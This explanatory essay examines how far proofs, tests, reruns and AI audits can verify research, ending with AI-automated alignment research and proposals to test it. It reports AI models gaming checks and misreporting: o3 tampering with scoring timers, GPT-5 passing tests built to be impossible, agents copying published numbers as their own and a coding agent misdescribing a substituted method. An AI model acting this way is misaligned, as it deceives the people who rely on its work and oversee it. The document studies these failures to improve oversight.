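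There is direct evidence that AI models cheat when tests are used to check their work. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks. For example, when o3 had to make a program faster, it sometimes interfered with the clock that measured the program's speed. On another set of tasks, the rate was 0.7%. METR thinks the rates probably differ because the models could see the whole scoring program in the first set.

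*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating more directly by changing the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. An agent that followed the instructions had to fail, so every pass counted as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. Hiding the tests from the agents almost eliminated cheating, but it also made honest work harder, because programmers use failed tests to find mistakes. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, so the rates they found may not apply to current models.

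### Which checks leave the most to exploit?

Suppose that the AI system can't change the check itself. The main kinds of check then differ in how completely they define a correct answer:

| Check | What it has to go on | What a system can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Proof kernel | Complete rules for a valid proof | A bug in the kernel or in the software and hardware beneath it |
| Test suite | Correct answers for some inputs | All the other inputs |
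| Statistical script | Rules for calculating a result | The choice of data and analysis |
| AI reviewer | Its own judgment of the text | Anything that sways this judgment |

A kernel leaves the least room for cheating because a system can fool it only through a mistake that developers can find and fix. The fix then applies to every proof, old or new.

Even a test suite with no mistakes leaves some cases untested. If a system can see the tests, it can write a program that gives right answers on them and wrong answers elsewhere. People can reduce this risk with hidden tests but can't eliminate it.

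A statistical script leaves more room to fool the checker because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Suppose a drug has no effect, and an AI agent tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 analyses it is over 99%. Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so the true chances are lower, but an agent can run thousands in a day. It can then report only a significant result, with a script that runs correctly and reproduces that result exactly.

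An AI reviewer comes last in the table because it has no fixed rules, so even a change in writing style can alter its verdict. A reviewer that must supply a counterexample belongs much higher.

The order depends on the system being unable to tamper with the check. If an agent can edit its tests, it can make faulty code pass without finding an input they miss. A kernel running in the same process as an agent's program is similarly exposed to tampering, so people should check an exported proof separately.

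### Bounties and impossible tasks

A large public bounty would be a good test of the verified kernels. The sponsor could pay anyone who gets both con-leche and con-ron to accept a proof of `False`, with smaller prizes for fooling only one. Entrants could use any AI system. OpenAI's search of Linux cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each flaw it found, so a prize of a few million dollars could pay for a serious search of a much smaller program.

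The bounty would have to stay open for years, because a month without a claim would mean little. If nobody claimed it after several new generations of models, people would have good reason to trust the kernels. The prize should also be large, because some people could earn more by keeping an exploit secret, for instance if verified software protects money.

A bounty tests whether a kernel can be fooled, but not whether agents try to fool it without being asked. Researchers could test the latter by adapting the method of *ImpossibleBench*. They could give agents false statements to prove in an isolated copy of Lean that has an old kernel with known bugs, and reward them only if the kernel accepts the proof. Because the statements are false, any accepted proof would be an exploit.

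## How much of an empirical claim can be checked?

Most research depends on measurements, which no proof kernel can check. Suppose a paper reports that a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg more than a placebo, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) of 2 to 8 mmHg. A reader can rely on this claim only if at least seven things are true, and each needs a different check.

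| What must be true | What can check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's numbers agree with each other | Arithmetic tools and AI reviewers | Whether the numbers came from the data |
| The code reproduces the numbers | An AI agent that reruns the code | Whether the code has errors |
| The analysis follows the registered plan | A person or AI system that compares the two | Whether the plan was sensible |
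| The conclusion follows from the statistical model | Statistical software or a proof assistant | Whether the model suits the trial |
| The model's assumptions hold | Diagnostic tests and alternative analyses | Assumptions about data that nobody collected |
| The data are real | Instrument records and inspections | Whether the instruments measured correctly |
| The effect occurs elsewhere | A new trial | Patients unlike those in either trial |

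Researchers file a registered plan, which describes their analysis, before they see the data. People need evidence from outside the paper to find out whether the data are real or whether the drug works elsewhere.

### Numbers that contradict each other

One check uses only the numbers in the claim. A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so the standard error here is 3/1.96, or about 1.53, and the estimate is 5/1.53 = 3.27 standard errors from zero. This gives a p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing, of about 0.001. Rounding in the paper could put it anywhere between about 0.0001 and 0.005. If the paper reports p = 0.03, at least one of its numbers is wrong.

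A program called statcheck recalculates p-values from the other statistics in a psychology paper. In 2016 Michèle Nuijten and colleagues reported that about half of the papers they ran it on had at least one p-value that didn't match the recalculated one.

The GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers described in the same year, needs only a mean and the number of people. Suppose 20 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper reports their mean as 3.48. Their answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so a mean of 3.48 is impossible. With 20 people, only 20 of every 100 two-decimal means are possible, so the test would catch about 80% of means with random wrong decimals. With 100 people or more, every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test can't detect any errors.

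Language models can compare almost any number in a paper with any other, whatever the format. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an article in *The Economist* about a check of 100 randomly chosen papers accepted by the top five economics journals in 2026. Refine, a company that verifies research, examined the papers with several AI models, and a person looked over the serious errors. The check flagged 4,158 issues, including mismatches between a table and the text, and one paper in ten had at least one grave error.

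None of these tools can detect a consistent set of false numbers. Someone who invents 20 answers and averages them correctly will pass GRIM.

### Rerunning the code

AI agents have become much better at reproducing published results. In 2024 the best agent solved 19% of the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents rerun the code behind papers. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomised trial with 103 teams, also run in 2024. Teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT reproduced the results 37% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the other teams.

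Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested two coding agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, including every task for 78% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% right, and often failed because it couldn't install missing software or correct a file path. The researchers had kept only results they could reproduce themselves, plus ten tasks with missing data or code, so success rates on an ordinary sample of papers would probably be lower.

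In those ten tasks, the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result from the files. The agents were good at recognising this until they saw the paper:

| Agent and tasks | Code and data only | Paper included | Paper included, and told to look for matching results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all tasks | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Claude Code, missing data or code | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
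| Codex, all tasks | 62.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| Codex, missing data or code | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

When the agents had the paper, they sometimes copied its numbers and presented them as their own results. This evidence covers only ten tasks and two models that are now several versions old, but an auditor can easily prevent such copying by withholding the paper until the agent has produced its numbers.

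Rerunning code also reproduces its mistakes. Anyone who reopened Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet would have got −0.1% again. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reports that over 85% of the results in 110 economics and political science papers were fully reproducible, although about a quarter of the papers had coding errors.

An agent that writes its own code from the paper's description won't copy such a mistake. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods for 48 papers, but not the original code or results. The best agent, running GPT-5.4, got the direction of an effect right 91% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". More than 80% of its estimates were within 1.96 standard errors of the published ones.

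Many of the mismatches came from details the papers left out. In one study, the agents had to guess which code in the dataset stood for the Democratic Party. One guessed 100, and another correctly guessed 200. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look more closely and doesn't prove that the paper is wrong. Kohler and colleagues also ran two agents several times on the same papers. Between runs of the same agent, 25% to 32% of estimates differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error, so a single run is weak evidence either way.

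Agents can now do this work on a scale that no team of people could. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used an agent to rerun the code on the data behind 4,452 articles from five leading economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles (78%), counting those in appendices. A small mismatch in an appendix may not affect an article's main result, so the 78% is not the share of articles that reach wrong conclusions.

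In other fields, the obstacle is often access to the materials. *ClaroAI-Bench* is a set of 35 biomedical papers for testing agents. Four of its five scores are for finding the data, getting access to them, obtaining the code and rebuilding the software environment, and the other is for reproducing the results.

### One dataset, many conclusions

An analysis can be reproducible and free of errors even if the researcher chose it for its result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same survey data and asked them whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. The instructions differed only in a short paragraph that gave the agent a belief for or against immigration. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

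Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration increases support for welfare, while agents with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report that it reduces support. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. The two groups of agents got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which model to report. A gap also appeared when the agents analysed scrambled data, in which immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare.

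Reviewers couldn't detect this from the reports. Across this question and three others, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 reports. Human experts examined 40 of them, and a majority of the experts passed 31. The experts saw a summary of the chosen model, much like a paper's methods section, but not the 99 models the agent had discarded. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 100 would cost $168.

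Access to the agents' logs helps a checker catch flawed analyses, but some bias still gets through. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), AI agents analysed three datasets in 4,946 runs. An AI auditor with the full logs rejected a third of the runs, including more than half of those in which agents were told to seek support for the hypothesis. Agents given the strongest such instructions declared the hypothesis supported more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. The instructions still affected the results among the runs that passed the audit.

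Miao and colleagues propose a statistic for this problem, the *m-value*. Many agents analyse the same data independently, and the m-value is the share of their analyses that give a result at least as extreme as the published one. If 20 of 1,000 analyses show the drug lowering blood pressure by 5 mmHg or more, the m-value is 0.02, and a reader should ask why the authors chose such an unusual analysis. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the analyses that human teams reported were among the most extreme 5%.

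A low m-value is a reason to suspect an analysis, but it doesn't show that the analysis is wrong. An expert may know about a source of bias that nearly all the agents overlook, and the correct analysis would then look extreme. The m-value also depends on which agents produce the comparison, since Bertran and colleagues found that different models reach different conclusions.

Schwartz and colleagues tested fragility more simply, by removing a single unit from the data and recalculating. In 963 of 1,908 articles, this changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Some of those estimates may have been close to zero, where a small absolute change is a large percentage, but a reader would still want to know that an estimate depended so much on one unit.

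A registered plan prevents researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing its result, if somebody compares the plan with the paper. Economists have begun to study whether AI can make this comparison (Clemens and Mahajan, 2026, *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans*). The plan also has to be detailed. When Miao and colleagues fixed in advance which quantity the agents should estimate, opposing beliefs still produced similar gaps between the agents' estimates, because many other choices remained open.

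### Where deduction stops

Observations never logically entail a general law. However many patients a drug has helped in a trial, it may not help the next one. Medvedev and colleagues point out that scientists usually reason in the other direction, by deriving predictions from theories and keeping the one that predicts best.

A proof about the drug would need added assumptions, as the proof about the balls in a box did. It might assume that random assignment made the two groups comparable and that patients who dropped out were like those who stayed. Lean can't provide evidence for either assumption.

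The assumption about dropouts can make a large difference. Suppose 120 patients start taking the drug and 20 drop out. The other 100 improve by an average of 5 mmHg more than the placebo group. If the 20 would have done 10 mmHg worse than the placebo group, the average for all 120 is

(100 × 5 − 20 × 10) / 120 = 2.5 mmHg,

half the reported effect. The measurements of the 100 patients are the same whether or not this is true, so no analysis of those measurements alone can reveal it. Eigner and colleagues accordingly list empirical claims that need validation against data among those that their tools don't cover, and their procedure never describes a statistical result as proved.

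The philosopher James Fetzer applied similar reasoning to software in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof about a program concerns an abstract machine that follows its rules by definition. People can learn only by observation whether a physical computer behaves like that machine. So nobody can prove that a program running on a real computer will do what it should.

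Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, replied in 1989 that this observation was correct but elementary, and that it was absurd to conclude that mathematical analysis of programs was useless. The logician Jon Barwise noted that the same gap between a model and the thing it describes exists throughout applied mathematics.

Fetzer is right that a proof doesn't guarantee what a machine will do, but that is a poor reason not to prove programs correct. A proof removes mistakes in the program's logic and leaves people with fewer things to test, such as the processor, which engineers can test billions of times in a few seconds. The assumptions behind a drug trial are much harder to test, so a proof settles a smaller part of the question there.

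### Who checks an AI audit?

In October 2026 a dispute among economists showed what can happen when anyone can audit published research. An anonymous author posted *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, an AI audit of 138 papers by one or both economists, often with co-authors. Their work on inequality and taxes is influential and politically contested. The economist Tyler Cowen publicised the audit on 28 October in a post with the same title.

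Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each audited every paper without seeing the other's work. They recalculated the main numbers from the authors' files and, where possible, from original sources such as tax statistics. A third agent tried to refute each finding and discarded those that did not hold up. It also looked for problems that both auditors had missed, and graded the remaining findings. The audit lists 2,035 problems and describes 147 as serious enough to change a headline number.

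Zucman rejected the audit. According to *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026), he replied that other researchers had scrutinised the original work for years and that its code and data were public. The audit came without the data or code that others would need to check it. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. considered that reason enough to ignore it, although he welcomes the falling cost of replication in general. Kelkar, a colleague of Saez and Zucman at Berkeley, is less hopeful. He expects cheap AI replication to help science when researchers cooperate, but to produce an endless series of papers and counter-papers when they use it against opponents.

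Economists can test individual findings against the public data, whoever made them. The totals are harder to assess, because they depend on what the agents counted as a problem. Refine's check of 100 papers by many economists flagged about 42 issues per paper, and the audit of Saez and Zucman lists about 15. The two checks used different methods and definitions, so comparing their totals doesn't show whose papers are better.

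The audit also reports that 97% of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction (703 of 722) make the paper's claim look stronger than it is. This could reflect a tendency in the papers or the audit's method. The third agent graded problems by how far they undermined the headline claim, so the agents might miss an error that made a claim too weak, or give it a low grade. To test this, the same agents could audit papers that reach opposite conclusions about inequality, with the authors' names removed. If about 97% of those errors also made the papers' claims look stronger, the figure would be little evidence about Saez and Zucman in particular.

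The author could make the audit much easier to check by publishing its instructions, logs and scripts. Economists could then examine a random sample of the 147 serious findings. Checking 50 of them at one a day would take one person ten weeks. If five of the 50 were wrong, then probably between about 5% and 20% of all 147 would be wrong. Each verdict would need reasons from a named person, because another anonymous AI audit would also need checking.

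### Laboratory work sets the pace

How quickly researchers can replicate a result depends on where the new data come from. In finance, markets produce new data every day. Schwartz and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Muravyev, who used an AI pipeline to rebuild the main results of 1,328 finance articles and re-estimated 1,005 of them on data from after the original sample period. In the social and behavioural sciences, *ReplicatorBench* (2026) found that agents could run computational experiments well but had trouble finding the new data needed for replication.

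In biology, people often have to produce the data in a laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system similar to CRISPR, a bacterial defense against viruses. CNN reported in October that nobody yet knew what the system did.

Another database search might show that the genes exist in more species, but not what the enzymes do in a cell. To learn that, biologists have to make the proteins, find out which molecules they act on, and test whether cells with these proteins survive something that kills other cells. Researchers described CRISPR's repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but did not show that they protect bacteria against viruses until 2007, or learn how to direct one of CRISPR's enzymes to cut chosen DNA until 2012. Biologists now have better tools and know what to look for, so the new system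 may take far less time to understand, but using more AI agents would not speed up experiments that have to wait for bacteria to grow.

### What would make more of the claim checkable?

**Signed instrument data** would give readers a reason to believe that measurements are real. A blood-pressure monitor could use a stored secret key to digitally sign each reading, along with the time and the device's serial number. If anyone later changed an 8 to a 3, the signature would no longer match, and a program could check thousands of records for such changes. Readers would also need a way to tell whether any readings were missing, such as consecutive numbering, because a researcher could otherwise delete inconvenient ones unnoticed.

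The signature wouldn't show whose blood pressure was measured. A dishonest researcher could measure one healthy volunteer 50 times under different names. Inspectors would still have to visit some clinics and confirm that the patients exist, but that is much less work than checking every number.

Registering analysis plans as code would remove most of the guesswork about whether an analysis followed its plan. Researchers could write the script before the trial, test it on simulated patients and file it with a public timestamp. An agent would then run the same script on the real data, and any change to the script would be visible line by line. Researchers sometimes have good reasons for a change, such as a broken instrument. In those cases, they could publish the original script's result alongside the new one. This approach would suit drug trials better than exploratory work, where scientists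 don't know at the start what they are looking for.

Automated laboratories and online studies could make replication cheaper. If two robotic laboratories used the same machine-readable instructions but separate supplies, a result that appeared in only one would point to a fault in the materials or equipment. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) suggests that agents may soon be allowed to run online studies with human participants, and that a large replication project that once took years may become one graduate student's summer project.

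Each online study would need to be registered publicly before it began, so that nobody could run many studies and report only the best. Many effects also take time to appear, whoever runs the experiment. AI agents could recruit patients for a blood-pressure trial in days, but the patients would have to take the drug for years before anyone could tell whether it prevents strokes.

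## Can AI research about AI be checked before it is relied on?

Researchers who study AI systems can run most of their experiments on computers within hours or days, and AI agents can run them too. Some of this research aims to make later AI systems safe, and companies use it when they decide whether to release a new model. If the research is wrong, the companies may find out only after the release.

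### How much AI research can AI do?

METR measures AI models' *time horizons*. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it succeeds at in half its attempts. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities AI research depends on are still improving rapidly but are getting harder to measure.

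One difficulty is cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time of the horizons barely changed under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

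METR also set tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can or will do. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. However, METR now rates the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Safety researchers do a lot of both kinds of work.

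Outsiders can't check some important claims about AI research. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. According to Cotra's summary of what remains, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI's own work is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued.

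Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, estimates from this that researchers' labour has sped up four to nine times. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power, so the algorithms alone must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that. The model is rough, but if it is even nearly right, people who check the research without AI are falling far behind those who produce it.

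### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. In eight tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, a model or a human expert described experiments and a separate coding agent ran them. The score compares how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same result. If an expert needs 20 hours on a graphics processor and a model needs 10, the model scores 2.

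Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best expert on each task, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average and the experts' cost $9,123.

These tasks suit AI systems because a program scores every attempt, usually in under ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four of the tasks without revealing the scoring method to the model. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts always had the scoring method, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would compare with people under equal conditions.

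Models were worse than experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different *seed*, the number that determines a program's random choices. A researcher who skips this step can mistake a chance improvement for a real one, but anyone with the code and enough computing power can repeat the run.

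### Four attempts at a paper

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI agents try to turn four machine-learning ideas into finished papers with little human help, and only one attempt succeeded.

| Idea | What went wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination between agents with no practice together | The coding agent drifted from the plan and fell back on familiar tools | Failed during the experiments |
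| Planning in a simulated world with random events | It replaced the planned method with a simpler one, and the experiments were poorly designed | Failed when the results were evaluated |
| A new way to train a model of a simulated world | A mistake in a comparison system led to one simplification after another | Failed when the results were evaluated |
| Detecting attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules | Agents lost track of earlier settings and files | Paper accepted |

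In the second attempt, training hit a time limit after 1% of its steps. The coding agent switched to a standard method and described it as more efficient and in line with the latest research. The new script might have run without errors, but it no longer tested the original idea. An evaluating agent was supposed to compare the results with the original hypothesis, but in most cases people noticed the experiment was failing and stopped it.

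The fourth paper went to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. The paper reported that a detection method did not work well. One of the three AI reviewers recommended a strong accept and found no significant weaknesses. The other two and a human reviewer rated the paper borderline, partly because it made few comparisons with other methods. Before submission, people had toned down the paper's overoptimistic claims, so the reviewers did not see what the agents would have claimed without human help.

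Those agents used models from 2025, but newer systems have similar problems. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-generated ideas that look promising until somebody carries them out, and code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm. Reviewers can't catch these problems just by reading the proposals and confirming that the code runs. One system in the survey wrote 100 papers in 228 hours, faster than one person could review them carefully.

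The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* examines what a reviewer could inspect and calls the lack of necessary material a "verification gap". Of 24 research systems, 20 came with code, but only nine came with the seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Nine systems could repeat the cycle of proposing, testing and revising on their own. Outside evidence confirmed the results inside that cycle for only one of these systems, which predates agents based on language models. Part of the gap would be easy to close by saving seeds and logs.

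### Which safety research can people check?

Safety research is easiest to check when a program can score it. For example, public benchmarks measure how often a model deceives or flatters its users. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports on agents that looked for training methods to reduce one such fault at a time. Their best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise their methods, while the people got one try. The study excluded the 2.4% of cases in which it detected cheating. The score can't show whether a model that deceives less on the benchmark also deceives less elsewhere.

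Other results come from experiments that a second team can rerun with new seeds, prompts or models. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating every safety result as provisional until other teams have tried to refute it, and rewarding those teams at least as well as the original team. This is reasonable because rerunning an experiment on a model is much cheaper than repeating a drug trial. But a result that holds for every current model may still fail for a more capable one.

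Whether a result will hold for a new model is often a matter of argument, because it can't be tested until that model exists. AI systems have trouble with such judgments, and people disagree about them. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals, and kept 92 pairs in which the researchers clearly preferred one proposal. They estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of those preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60%, where guessing would give 50%. People would presumably agree less about the pairs that Baig and colleagues left out. METR (2026) included rated conceptual arguments among its five tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Such tests can show that a model agrees with expert judges, but the judges may be wrong.

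A decision to release a model usually depends on all of this work. A company with excellent scores and experiments that anyone can rerun may still need to argue that these results apply to the new model.

### Carlsmith's case for automation

*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems behave as people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people have a real chance of safely handing this work to AI systems, and that they may need to because human researchers could be too slow. The AI system would have to be about as good as the best human alignment researchers, but not vastly superhuman, and people would need good reason to trust its work.

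Carlsmith says people can come to trust AI research by examining the work itself or by examining the system that produced it, for example by studying how its training carries over to new tasks. Examining the work is easiest for experiments, because scientists have long experience of judging them. He therefore suggests automating experimental research first and using it to learn much more about how models generalise and what happens inside them. That knowledge could then give people grounds to trust AI systems with conceptual research, which is harder to judge. He doesn't think success is assured, and one of his worries is that companies won't allow enough time.

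The most detailed reply comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the plan could fail even if the AIs doing the research have no hidden aims. Even routine experiments require judgments with no clear standard, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret them. So automating the experiments also automates some of the conceptual work that Carlsmith would leave until later.

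Somebody must also combine the results into one estimate of how safe the next model is. Suppose ten papers each find the model safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, that chance rises to about 10%. Copies of one AI system are especially likely to share assumptions that nobody has written down.

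Scientists usually correct such mistakes over time, as later work contradicts earlier work. Bowkis and colleagues think waiting for this is too dangerous here, because people might discover the mistake only when a released system causes serious harm. The plan also uses each generation of AI systems to assess the next. If each assessment has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that the first ten are all right is about 82%.

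Carlsmith's supporters can answer that human researchers also share assumptions, misjudge evidence and have to assess one model after another. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains errors, but expect AI errors to be harder to find. Some would be unlike any mistake a person would make. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Their paper doesn't measure how common such errors are, so it gives a good reason to test Carlsmith's plan before relying on it, but doesn't show that the plan would fail.

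### Errors that survive because they look right

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be harder to spot. Their strongest reason is that companies train AI systems on people's approval, which removes the errors that graders notice and leaves the others.

Suppose a batch of papers contains 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If the AI system corrects the 50 errors they catch, 5 obvious and 45 subtle ones remain. A second round of reviewers with the same blind spots would catch 4.5 of each kind on average, or 18% of the remaining errors, down from 50% in the first round. Training repeats this process many times, so the catch rate could approach 10%.

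This affects each way of checking research differently:

- A kernel still rejects invalid proofs, so the errors that survive are in statements that look like the intended ones.
- Code comes to pass the tests it was trained on, and its remaining bugs affect inputs outside them.
- AI reviewers miss more of the errors of a system that was trained on their verdicts.
- A random sample becomes misleading, because its bound depends on the catch rate. After 300 checks without an error, the bound is 2% if people catch half of all errors, but 10% if they catch only a tenth.
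- Experts who read for understanding may be persuaded by an explanation that was shaped to persuade experts.

Replication holds up best, because the producer can't choose how new data will turn out. But repeating a badly designed experiment reproduces its flaw.

*Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026), which describes AI agents that design algorithms and prove things about them, notes that a faulty argument may come from an honest mistake or from training to appear correct. People can't easily tell which by looking. Errors that come from training have already passed many rounds of grading, so the rate at which a check catches random mistakes is a poor guide to how often it will catch them.

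### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers would rather prove that an AI system is safe than rely on a body of experiments. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

1. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
2. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
3. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

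For an AI system that runs an electricity grid, the world model would be equations for how current flows when switches open and close. The specification might require that no line carries more than its limit. The verifier would prove that no action the system can take breaks this rule, or that the probability of breaking it is below some bound.

One objection is that the world model is itself an empirical claim. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can model the physical world completely enough, or measure its current state well enough, to get strong guarantees about what an AI system will do in it. The proof about drones that fly at perfectly constant speed fails for this reason.

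Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can cover a range of possibilities, with a proof that holds for all of them. It can also assign probabilities where scientists are unsure. People can inspect the model and test its predictions. Once the system is running, a monitor can compare those predictions with what happens and switch the system to a simpler, safer mode if the two differ.

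This answer works well for a power grid, where engineers know the equations and can measure the currents, but poorly for a chatbot that gives medical or political advice, because nobody has equations for what millions of people will do after reading that advice. A range wide enough to cover everything they might do would probably be too wide for a proof based on it to be useful.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme. It has mainly produced mathematical theory, early tools for writing models and specifications, and trial projects in particular industries. None of these amounts to a guarantee about a general-purpose AI system. AI systems have made verification much easier, as Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries show, but people still have to decide what the specification should require and check whether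 the world model is true.

### Planting flaws in safety research

Carlsmith and his critics disagree about how many serious flaws people would catch in AI-generated safety research, which is something researchers could measure. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one AI system hide errors in a collection of papers and having people look for them with AI help. They also suggest using finished projects newer than a model's training data, so that the experimenters have answers the model wasn't trained on.

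A trial could combine these ideas. The organisers would take completed safety studies and plant ordinary mistakes in some copies, such as a missing control or two swapped labels. In others, they would plant flaws that an AI system had revised until a reviewer approved the paper. They would leave the rest without planted flaws to measure false alarms. Experts, AI reviewers, experts with AI help and teams that could rerun the experiments would each review the papers without knowing which kind of copy they had.

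The important result would be the difference between the two catch rates. With 100 flaws of each kind, the trial could reliably distinguish a 60% catch rate from a 40% one. If the rates were similar, Carlsmith's plan would look considerably safer. If reviewers caught far fewer of the revised flaws, every catch rate from trials with ordinary planted errors would be too optimistic for this purpose.

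Conceptual arguments need a different test because few of them have known answers. Researchers could, for example, give an AI system only the evidence available before a particular model came out and ask which safety results would still hold for that model. Because the model now exists, they can run the experiments and score the forecasts. Human experts who had not seen the results could make the same forecasts for comparison.

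Companies would have to supply much of the material, including logs of failed projects, which they rarely publish. They would also need to repeat the trial with each new generation of models, since models that are better at research may also be better at producing flaws that reviewers miss.
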